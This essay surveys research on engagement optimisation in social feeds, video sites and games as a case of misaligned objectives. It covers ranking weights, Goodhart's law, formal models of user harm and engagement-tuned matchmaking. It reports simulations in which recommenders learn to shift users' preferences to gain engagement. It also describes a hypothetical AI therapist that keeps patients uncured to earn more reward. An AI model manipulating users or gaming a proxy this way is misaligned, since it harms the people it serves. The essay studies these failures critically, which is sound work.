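# Over-optimising engagement in games, video and social media as a case of misaligned objectives

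## Engagement metrics and the case against optimising them alone

Companies that run social media feeds, video sites and online games compete for people's time and tune their products to raise engagement. They rely on machine-learned predictions and continual experiments with live users. Engagement is any measurable user action, such as a click, a like, a comment, a minute watched or a match played. It is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that matters but is hard to measure. According to a well-known argument from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, users end up worse off if a company optimises engagement alone and pushes hard enough. They may, for instance, use a product compulsively, meaning that they want to cut down but do not. The proposed remedy is to add the objectives that engagement leaves out.

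### How a company tunes a feed

When someone opens a social media app, a recommender system (the algorithm that selects and orders what each user sees) has to pick a handful of posts out of a great many. The company may want a contented user who returns tomorrow and looks at advertisements, but nobody can trace that return to one post today. Companies use engagement instead because they can see within moments whether the user reacted to a post or scrolled on. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, gives this explanation and puts engagement prediction at the core of almost every social media feed.

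The prediction comes in parts. For each candidate post, models estimate the chance that this user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. A ranking formula then multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has set, and adds up the results:

score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + …

The post with the highest score goes to the top. Twitter published its scoring formula in 2023, the first major platform to do so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Its successor X released far more code in August 2026, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists the weights in that release as 0.5 for a predicted like, 1 for a predicted repost, 5 for a predicted reply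 and −234 for a predicted report to the moderators.

Suppose two posts could go at the top of one user's feed, and only likes and replies count towards their ranking. The chances below are invented, but the reply weight of 5 comes from X.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
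| An angry claim about a politician | 4% | 3% | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The angry post ranks first when replies have a weight of 5, but lowering that weight to 2 puts the photo first, even though the user's tastes and both posts are unchanged. The order flips at 4. A penalty can also put the photo first. If replies still have a weight of 5, and the user has a 0.3% chance of tapping "not interested" on the angry post and a 0.1% chance on the photo, X's August weight of −43 for that tap lowers the angry post's score to 0.04 and the photo's to 0.11.

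*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply the predicted chance of each action, so one actual reply does not equal ten actual likes. Rare actions get large weights partly because their predicted chances are so small. X also keeps changing the weights. Mick, a commentator who keeps a running account of the public code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, found that by early December the "not interested" penalty had grown to −55.72 and the like weight to 0.708.

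Video sites use the same kind of ranking system but optimise a different quantity. Narayanan wrote in 2023 that YouTube ranked videos by expected watch time, so a video that nobody clicks scores zero and one that the viewer abandons after a minute scores one minute. According to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities* (2022), Netflix began with star ratings, a stated preference (what people say they want when asked), then moved to engagement and eventually to whether subscribers stay. Game designers can tune opponents, difficulty and rewards instead of ordering a list of posts, and track the number of matches played and the share of players who stop.

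### Four meanings of "maximise"

Retention means whether users come back, measured for example by daily active users. A company can pursue retention in one part of its operation and engagement in another, so the claim that "the platform maximises engagement" is ambiguous. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which a metric can serve as a target, meaning the quantity that an algorithm or a team is instructed to raise. The paper followed a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms.

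The top-level objectives are company goals, such as daily active users, revenue or the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. Each product team also has its own goals, typically over six to twelve months. The company checks progress against a holdout group of users who stay on the old version for months, which shows the long-run effect of the changes. Each change must also pass a launch test, an A/B test that randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares clicks, views and quality, usually for one or two weeks. The lowest-level objective is the ranking formula, which uses predicted clicks and likes.

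Critics who accuse a company of optimising for engagement often mean its ranking formula, while a company that denies it often means its top-level goals, so both can be right. The formula and the goals can even conflict. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed whose formula included fewer quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is viewing it, for instance as clickbait. After one month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. A launch test would probably have led Facebook to drop the quality scores, whereas the two-year results favoured keeping them.

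### The argument and the objections to it

Laid out in steps, the case against optimising engagement alone looks like this, with the main objection after each step.

1. Companies tune their products to a measurable target. Yet most platforms already give substantial weight to quality scores, as Cunningham and colleagues report, and five of the seven at their workshop used item-level surveys, which ask a user about one item, such as whether it was worth their time.
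2. The target tracks what users value only in part. Economists often assume the opposite, that what people choose shows what they want (revealed preference), and *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, accordingly takes higher retention to reflect greater consumer welfare.
3. The tuning is strong enough to reach places where the target and the value part. Sceptics answer that existing recommenders mostly make noisy guesses about what people already like.
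4. What the target omits then suffers. In typical platform experiments, however, changes to ranking seldom move satisfaction or well-being by enough to measure.
5. So companies should add the missing objectives. But each addition is one more proxy, and repairing one fault can cause another: Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, warn that a move from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait and increase addiction.

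The claim with the firmest support is that engagement and value differ, and some of the evidence comes from the companies. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts near the edge of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. Many of the workshop's participants had found negative correlations between quality scores and predicted engagement. The size of the gap is less certain. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), it is unresolved whether watch time follows satisfaction or favours videos that people do not value in retrospect.

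There is also little doubt that ranking affects how much time people spend on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram put some users on roughly chronological feeds in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. These figures don't directly measure whether the extra time was good for people. The experiments detected no effect on well-being, but an effect too small for a short test to detect could still matter across a billion people and several years, so the results do not refute the claim that ranking causes harm. They also cast doubt on the proposed remedy, because if changes to ranking barely affect well-being, adding objectives to the ranking may barely affect it either.

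### Goodhart's law

The first two steps don't guarantee harm, because an imperfect measure can still be useful. The argument is incomplete without a reason why optimising the measure would make it worse, and the usual reason is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical patterns usually break down when people try to use them for control. The popular version of the law is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone makes it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms.

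Regressional Goodhart arises when a metric equals the goal plus random error. A video may have a high watch time because people value it or because some of them fell asleep while it ran, and a system that selects for watch time picks both kinds. If value and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a video with ten minutes more watch time than average will on average have only five minutes' worth of extra value. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, suggests that it is also the easiest Goodhart effect to correct, since a statistician can discount the score in advance. It gives critics of engagement metrics little support, because in this simple model more watch time still means more value on average.

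Extremal Goodhart is more serious. Among people who watch for ten minutes to an hour a day, longer viewing may well go with more enjoyment. A system that has learned this pattern and pushes someone to watch for five hours has left the range in which the pattern held. The extra viewing now replaces sleep, and longer viewing may go with less enjoyment.

In causal Goodhart, a company changes a metric without changing what made it informative. For example, players who log in to a game every day may tend to be those who enjoy it. Rewarding daily log-ins will increase them but may not change how much players enjoy the game.

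Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site. X faces the same problem, and in November 2026 it added labels for posts that fish for replies. X says it no longer counts predicted replies when ranking a post with such a label, although Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule was already live. X also keeps some of its moderation systems closed because, Kumari reports, it fears that spammers would use the details to get around them.

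Over-optimisation means raising a proxy past the point where doing so still serves the goal it stands for. The extra optimisation can waste effort or do damage. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and prove that which form applies depends on how often the metric differs from the goal by a very large amount. Anyone who claims that engagement ranking hurts users has to show that the strong form applies.

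### Who has made the argument, and how strongly

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the boldest version of the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm built to maximise clicks does best by changing its users so that they become more predictable, and that people with more extreme political views are more predictable. He listed the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage at length. The post accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but argues that existing ones probably don't, because changing what a person wants is hard and the gain would be negligible compared with that from showing people what they would click on anyway. One reply pointed to a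 Facebook experiment that used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to adjust notifications. The experiment shows at most that such an algorithm could gain from changing people.

In a post on the same forum, Vendrov and Nixon argued that the big feeds optimise metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about" and called the result extremely addictive. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years every year. Vendrov and Nixon assumed that better-aligned systems would make that time 1% better, which puts the annual loss at a million years of healthy life. Vendrov added a note expressing very low confidence that the post's numbers meant anything.

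The alignment researcher Rohin Shah then went through the post's evidence of harm and found links to two news articles, a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and a paper on phones and cognitive capacity. He asked why anyone should blame recommenders for the effect in the last paper when the cause could as easily be email. He was not convinced either way about whether a major problem existed. A note added to the post on 18 October 2021 acknowledged that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". According to the note, the main argument did not strongly depend on that evidence. This is fair, because the post's chief claim was that work on recommenders would be good practice for aligning more powerful AI.

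Jonathan Stray made a more practical case in 2020, in the Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*. He argued that first-generation systems used obvious metrics such as engagement, that these had bad side effects, and that companies could choose better ones, as Facebook and YouTube had begun to do. But he objected that Facebook had published no evaluation of whether its users benefited. A year later, he and four co-authors found that designers across the industry followed the same routine. They notice a problem such as clickbait, train a classifier on human labels to detect it, and adjust the ranking. This works for one problem at a time, usually after the problem has spread, and it favours problems that the designers and their friends happen to notice. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a synthesis by experts in fields from law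 to psychology, treated the difficulty of specifying the right objective as well known.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) is the most recent restatement and is close to Russell's in ambition. It defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between what algorithms do well, which is predict observable behaviour, and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. Lerman derives the mismatch from three mechanisms. First, quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, so systems learn to elicit them. Second, what people click on becomes the next round of training data. Third, the effects compound across millions of users into collective ones, such as hostility between political groups. Because none of this requires an algorithm that plans to change anybody's mind, it is easier to believe than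 Russell's account. But Lerman also presents rising mental health concerns as a consequence of the mismatch, while granting that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health at all. Her framework there explains an effect whose existence and size are still in question.

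## Models of how a single target leaves users worse off

Goodhart's law leaves open whether raising a proxy will harm anyone, but several groups of computer scientists and economists have built mathematical models in which it does. These models show which assumptions are enough to produce harm, so that readers can check those assumptions against real products. A model can't establish that a particular app hurts its users.

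### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach, and the host can't tell which by looking at the bowl. Similarly, a company can't tell from how long people scroll whether they enjoy it or wish something would stop them.

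Their user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app, and the authors treat its preferences as what the user really wants. Four numbers describe a session:

- p is the pull of the content, the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop.
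- q is the span of real interest, the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.

A session has two parts. In the first, the user is still interested. After each item, the user loses interest with probability 1 − q, so this part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as rolling a six takes six throws on average. Each item gives the user value v but takes up time worth W, for a net gain of v − W.

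In the second part the user has had enough but can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The chance of at least one unwanted item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) items on average. These items are worth nothing and still cost W each. Adding the two parts gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

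If the expected utility is negative, the reflective self foresees this and never opens the app.

If W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8, the user wants five items on average and gains 5 from them. The pull affects only how many unwanted items the user consumes.

| Pull (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
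| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The user quits once the pull exceeds 5/6. A company that raised the pull gradually would see sessions lengthen until they suddenly stopped. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the pull changes, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

Content that is hard to put down is often also more enjoyable, so increasing pull to lengthen sessions can help the user at first. Suppose each item's value rises with its pull, so that v = 2 + p. As p goes from 0 to 0.55, sessions grow from 5 items to 6.2 and utility rises from 5 to about 6.5. Increasing pull further is over-optimisation, because sessions keep growing while utility falls. At a pull of about 0.9, sessions reach 14.5 items and utility is zero.

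### What session length cannot reveal

A change to the feed might double the average session from 5 items to 10. If it does so by raising q from 0.8 to 0.9, the content holds people's real interest for longer and utility doubles to 10. If it does so by raising p from 0 to 5/6, utility drops to zero. Both changes would pass an A/B test that compares average session lengths.

The company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model sells no advertisements and wants only to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it can't observe their utility and uses session length instead. The model responds to the common view that the profit motive causes the trouble. Kleinberg and colleagues don't deny that profit can make things worse, but they identify measurement as a separate problem. If they are right, the same problem would affect a non-profit platform that steered by session length, or a volunteer's browser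 plugin that re-ranked the feed by past activity.

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that users lack self-control. In its model, a user sees two items at a time and picks the better one, or neither. Engagement measures whether the user picked something, but not how much they liked it. Most people mildly dislike niche items and a few love them, so a feed of popular items gets the most picks. The paper compares this feed with one that starts by offering one popular and one niche item, then drops the niche items for users who keep passing them over. For a company that cares almost as much about the future as the present, the mixed feed gives users 53% more utility and reduces engagement by 0.12%.

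The 53% comes from an extreme case, in which very few users love the niche items but those few love them almost without limit, and nearly all of the gain goes to those users. In the paper's simulations with less extreme tastes, the popular-only feed again gained very little engagement and substantially reduced utility.

Engagement can also be a good guide to utility. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging feed can be worse for the user than the best available feed only if it has more pull or holds the user's interest for longer with items of lower value, such as a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. With no pull, a q of 0.9 and items worth 1.3 each, sessions last 10 items but utility is only 3.

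If no content has much pull and all of it is worth about the same, neither can happen to any great extent, and the most engaging feed is close to the best one. The user's loss is then at most

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where α is the highest pull of any content, β is the most that average item value can differ from a typical value v₀, and T is the session length on the feed that is best for the user. With α = 0.1, β = 0.05, v₀ = 2 and T = 5, the loss is at most 0.73 out of a utility of roughly 5. The authors compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

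A company could ask users how they felt about a session to help tell whether they were interested or just found it hard to stop. It could also suggest a break, since people who are still interested will carry on and those who couldn't stop will tend to leave. The number of visitors is another sign. As content becomes harder to stop using, people with better things to do stop coming, while the rest stay longer. A company that tracks retention as well as session length therefore has some protection against mistaking long sessions for interest.

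### A target that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine a target that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. The model doesn't depend on the person having inner conflicts.

Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. The higher an attribute already is, the more of this limit each further increase uses up. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the target but leave out diversity and well-being, which are harder to measure.

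Suppose the recommender starts with revenue and engagement quality at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.8 each. It then raises revenue and engagement quality equally.

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Target | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.8 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

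The early steps raise the total, because revenue and engagement quality start out low and can be raised with little loss elsewhere. After 5, each further step lowers the total, and beyond 6.8 it is lower than at the start. The total includes advertising revenue, so it measures what the designers care about and not just what users get. By the time the total peaks, the sum of the other three components has already fallen from 15.6 to 15.

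The total never falls below 14.1 on this path because the budget depends on squares. A well-being of −3 would use as much of the budget as 3, so pushing well-being below zero gains nothing for the target.

The theorem about unlimited loss needs a different constraint, under which lowering any attribute makes room to increase the others. It also assumes that moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or bad state, and that the machine pushes the target to its limit. Under these assumptions, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that total value ends up below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

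In a made-up example, revenue A and user well-being B are limited by the constraint that e^A + e^B is at most 100. If both start at 3.9, the total is 7.8. Cutting well-being to 0 raises revenue to 4.595. Cutting it further, to −100, raises revenue only to 4.605 and brings the total down to about −95. A machine that targets only revenue would still make the second cut, because it raises revenue by 0.01. No sensible company would pursue such a tiny gain, and users would leave if their well-being kept falling, so the unlimited loss is best read as a warning about very strong optimisers. The rise and fall in the first table needs much weaker assumptions.

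One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to forbid the machine to change the attributes that the target omits. Any gain in the target is then a real gain. In the four-attribute example, however, this prevents improvement as well as harm. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6.8 each, revenue and engagement quality are already as high together as the budget allows, so the total stays at 17.6. The remedy also requires the machine to protect things that nobody has listed or measured.

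The other remedy is to update the target repeatedly. At each check, the designer targets whichever attributes would add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, the designer targets revenue and engagement quality, and stops when all four attributes reach 5. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly compared with how often the designer checks. A wasteful machine could destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny amount of revenue between two checks, and the only safe course would be to switch it off at once. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible total, under further assumptions about diminishing returns.

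Companies already revise their ranking formulas often, so their practice resembles repeated updating more than a single fixed target. But the designer in the model knows how much each attribute matters at every check, while a company that left out well-being because it couldn't measure it lacks that knowledge.

Adding to the target can also make outcomes worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a target that rewards both the true goal and a step on the way to it. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100, each round at the step before it is worth −1, and after each success the machine must wait about 100 rounds for another chance. Pursuing the goal then averages about 1 per round. If the target awards 5 for being at the intermediate step, staying there forever scores 5 per round on the target but has a true value of −1 per round, the worst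 possible result.

The paper applies this general theory, which is not specific to feeds, to a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. If the target rewards each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion, the therapist may do best by prompting them indefinitely, because a cured patient stops coming. The danger arises when the goal is hard to reach repeatedly but the step towards it is easy to repeat.

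### How well the assumptions fit

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that items are independent, that the feed doesn't adapt during a session and that users don't change. Real feeds adapt to each swipe, and people form habits. They leave relaxing these assumptions to future work. They also distinguish pull from addiction, in which past use changes how much a person enjoys later use.

The assumption that most affects the size of the harm is that the reflective self correctly predicts how a session will go. Under this assumption, no one in the model does worse on average than if the app didn't exist, so raising the pull can at most remove the whole benefit. People who misjudge the pull can do worse. In the example above, someone who expects a pull of 0.5 but meets one of 0.9 opens the app expecting a utility of 4 and gets −4. Anyone who uses this model to argue that an app is worse than nothing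 therefore has to show that people misjudge its pull, or that something else keeps them from staying away.

One could also question whether the reflective self's preferences should always take priority. A person may later be glad that they spent an unplanned evening watching videos. The model excludes this possibility by giving every item after the planned end a value of zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model makes the doubtful assumption that the attributes always compete. Some do, since two posts can't both have the top slot and an hour spent scrolling can't be spent sleeping. But a well-made documentary may both raise watch time and teach people something. When the target and the omitted attributes rise together, optimising the target doesn't require sacrificing the others.

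*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, which found that personalised rankings produced substantially more consumer surplus than showing everyone the same bestseller order, although the gains were uneven. But consumer surplus is usually inferred from people's choices, so the result can't show whether those choices were right.

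### When users and creators respond

Users in the models so far are passive, except that they can leave. Real users sometimes scroll past a tempting video on purpose so that the app will stop showing them similar ones. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-selves model to such users. The reflective self decides whether to engage with each item, and the impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm infers the type of user from these decisions.

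Suppose tempting items hold a user for ten minutes on average and more rewarding ones for five. An algorithm that maximises time will keep recommending the tempting items unless the user refuses them more than half the time. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Shirali proves that users who plan beyond a critical horizon can steer the algorithm, while the rest end up with the recommendations that best serve its objective. Letting users send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, shortens this horizon considerably. The "not interested" button on X is roughly this kind of signal, if the company gives it enough weight.

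Creators respond too, and they have more at stake. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations by putting effort into quality, which users like, and into tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users reject any post that has negative value to them.

In one version of the model, a post's value to the user is its quality, minus its tricks, plus a baseline of 1, and its engagement is its quality plus its tricks. If tricks take no effort, a creator who makes a post of quality 0.5 can add tricks worth 1.5 before users reject it. The post then has an engagement of 2 and a value to the user of 0. If the platform recommended posts at random instead, creators would have no reason to add quality or tricks, and the user would get the baseline of 1. Immorlica and colleagues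 prove that when users are all alike and the baseline is positive, engagement ranking always leaves them worse off than random recommendations. With two types of user, either method can leave users better off.

A more surprising result is that ranking by engagement can reduce total engagement. This happens only when there are many types of user who differ widely in how much they tolerate tricks. Under engagement ranking, each creator targets one type, and such a small share of the audience doesn't justify investing much in quality. If the platform ranked by quality instead, creators would compete for all users and invest more, which would raise total engagement. When users are alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking. Quality ranking is also an idealised benchmark, because no company can directly observe how much a creator has invested in quality.

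Another theorem bears on X's fear that spammers would exploit a fully public ranking system. In the model with identical users, the quality of what people see falls when tricks take more effort, because creators still use them and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the ranking formula, which would make tricks easier, may improve quality. That conclusion depends on creators competing as the model describes, with every post giving its users at least as much as they would get elsewhere, so it doesn't cover spammers who don't care whether users come back.

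The paper tested one prediction, that high-quality posts also carry more tricks, on data from Twitter. It used likes to measure quality and angry language to measure tricks. The correlation in the engagement-ranked feed was positive but weak, at 0.13. It may not reflect quality at all, since people could be liking the posts for their anger.

### Changing what users want

All the models above assume that users' tastes are fixed. Stuart Russell's claim that an algorithm maximising clicks will make people more predictable assumes that tastes can change. For the claim to be true, what people see must influence what they later want, some tastes must be more profitable to the platform than others, and the algorithm must be able to learn this and act on it.

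*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how a system that has to predict clicks can become more accurate, either by modelling its users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Whether it learns to change them may depend on how it is trained, even if the target stays the same.

Researchers built a toy news site on which seeing an article always raises a user's interest in its topic, and users who see little of interest visit less often. A simple recommender learned to predict clicks. In half of the trials, they added population-based training, a method that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Under this method, a learner whose earlier choices happened to make its users more predictable scores better and gets copied, although no learner plans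 ahead. The recommender became accurate sooner with this method, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed more quickly.

The researchers acknowledge that they wrote the drift into the simulation, so its presence proves nothing. They found that an ordinary-looking change in training increased the drift, but only in learners with more than 60% accuracy. Moving the learners between different copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, removed the problem in two simpler tests but didn't work well on the news site.

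Evans and Kasirzadeh, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), used causal diagrams to trace how a recommender could raise its reward by changing its users' preferences. They then ran a simulation in which Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, learned to shift users' preferences. They argue that methods that prevent similar tampering in other systems won't work for recommenders.

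*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) contains the most detailed simulation. Each simulated user's tastes are represented as a direction on a circle, and users slowly adopt tastes that the content they expect will satisfy. Users with tastes near either of two points on the circle choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The paper compares a short-sighted recommender, which considers only the next choice, with a far-sighted one trained to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. It scores the chosen items by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

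| Recommender | Engagement, by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by moving nearly everyone to the same region of the circle, where they chose items that their earlier selves would have found worthless. The short-sighted one moved people in the same direction, but less strongly. A system can therefore shift tastes without any incentive to do so, and making recommenders short-sighted doesn't fully prevent this.

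The penalty largely prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the far-sighted recommender without the penalty. The method also penalises any departure from the two reference tastes, including changes a person would welcome, such as coming to enjoy jazz. The researchers accept that keeping people's tastes fixed would be undesirable.

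These simulations show that systems trained with standard methods can learn to change users when doing so increases reward. They don't show that it would increase reward on a real platform, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which it would. Field experiments do support the first condition, that content influences people. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which what people saw affected their moods, beliefs and preferences, but these don't show that a recommender has learned to exert such influence because it raises engagement. In 2022 they wrote that the extent of undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences in practice had "yet to be measured".

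## Games: matchmaking, difficulty and rewards tuned to keep people playing

In 2017, researchers at the game publisher Electronic Arts (EA) described two algorithms that explicitly target engagement and tested one of them on live players. Games therefore let researchers compare the theoretical models with a working product.

### The numbers that studios watch

Studios track how many people return to a game one, seven and thirty days after installing it. Unity, which makes software for building games, lists these among the key measures of retention. In 2025 the median mobile game kept about 22% of its players on day 1, 4% on day 7 and 0.7% on day 30, according to *Mobile retention benchmarks 2026* (Iljuk, 2026), a summary of data from the analytics company GameAnalytics. The top tenth of games kept about 40%, 12% and 4%.

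Many of GameAnalytics' clients are small and early-stage studios, which may lower its figures. A report by the measurement company Adjust, covered in PocketGamer.biz's *Mobile accounts for 55% of total games revenue in 2025* (2026), put day-1 retention at 27%.

Studios also track session length, rounds played and spending per player. Most people who play a free game never pay, so its income comes from advertisements and from purchases by a minority of players. Both fall when players leave. When a team changes a level or a reward, it usually runs an A/B test to measure the effect on some of these numbers.

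### Pairing players so that fewer quit

Online games with two sides need a matchmaker, a program that decides who plays whom. The usual approach is to pair people of similar skill. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, proposed choosing the pairs that lead the fewest people to stop playing. Their method, engagement-optimised matchmaking, has four steps:

1. For every possible pair in the waiting pool, estimate from skill ratings how likely each player is to win, lose or draw.
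2. For each result, predict each player's chance of quitting, using their last ten matches and how often they have played recently.
3. Weight those chances by how likely each result is, and add up the two players' totals. This gives the expected number of quitters for the pair.
4. Find the set of pairs with the lowest overall total. Standard algorithms can do this quickly without trying every combination.

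The method relies on a link between players' recent results and how likely they are to quit. In one EA game, 5.1% of players who had just lost three matches in a row stopped playing for at least a week, compared with about 2.65% of those who had lost two and then won. The figure was 3.7% after three straight wins and 4.9% after two wins and then a loss.

With these rates, the fairest matches can cause more players to quit. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally strong and have each lost their last two matches, while Cal and Dee are equally weak and have each won their last two. Ann and Ben would each beat Cal or Dee 90% of the time, and there are no draws.

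| Pairing | Match | First player's chance of winning | Expected quitters per 1,000 such matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest | Ann v Ben | 50% | 77.5 |
| Fairest | Cal v Dee | 50% | 86 |
| Fewest quitters | Ann v Cal | 90% | 76.75 |
| Fewest quitters | Ben v Dee | 90% | 76.75 |

Under the fair pairing, 163.5 players quit, compared with 153.5 under the lopsided one. A win does more to keep Ann playing, who would otherwise have lost three in a row, than to keep Cal, who has been winning. The matchmaker therefore gives Cal an opponent who will probably beat him.

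The example assumes that match results cause the differences in quitting rates, which may not be true. People who lose three times in a row may be weaker or less keen players who were about to leave anyway. If so, giving them a win would reduce quitting by less than the table suggests.

Chen and colleagues also worked out when skill matching would be the best policy if quitting depended only on the next result. If two players are together less likely to quit after a draw than after one wins and the other loses, skill matching is best because it produces the most draws. If they are more likely to quit after a draw, skill matching is the worst policy. But in the game the researchers studied, about 20% of matches ended in draws however far apart the players were in skill, so the new method's advantage had to come from players' histories.

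The researchers tested the method only in simulation, using models fitted to 36.9 million matches played by 1.68 million people in the first half of 2016. A simulated player counted as retained if they played again within eight hours. With 100 players waiting to be matched, the method retained about 1% fewer than skill matching, but with 200 to 500 waiting, it retained 0.3% to 0.9% more. The paper also mentions a 15% gain, which comes from compounding 0.7% over twenty rounds. However, only about 52% of simulated players returned after each round, and at that rate about two in a million would remain after twenty.

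A newer paper, *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, reports larger gains, again from a model. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei plan matches over many rounds, so they can also choose a match for its effect on the later mix of players. Using 5.4 million matches from the chess site Lichess, they estimated 4–6% more engagement than with skill matching, according to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026). They also found that letting people pay for an advantage can raise engagement when most players are unskilled. A studio that looked only at engagement would count that as an improvement even if players disliked it.

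### Choosing difficulty along a player's path

The second EA algorithm did reach live players. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes its use in a mobile puzzle game where players line up three or more items of the same colour. The game has more than two hundred levels, and players must beat each one to unlock the next.

The target is the total number of rounds a person plays before they quit or finish the game. At each level and attempt, the algorithm can choose the chance of winning, w, within limits. Let a be the chance that the player quits after a win and b the chance after a loss, both estimated from past players at the same point. Then:

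expected rounds from here = 1 + w(1 − a) × (expected rounds from the next level) + (1 − w)(1 − b) × (expected rounds from another attempt)

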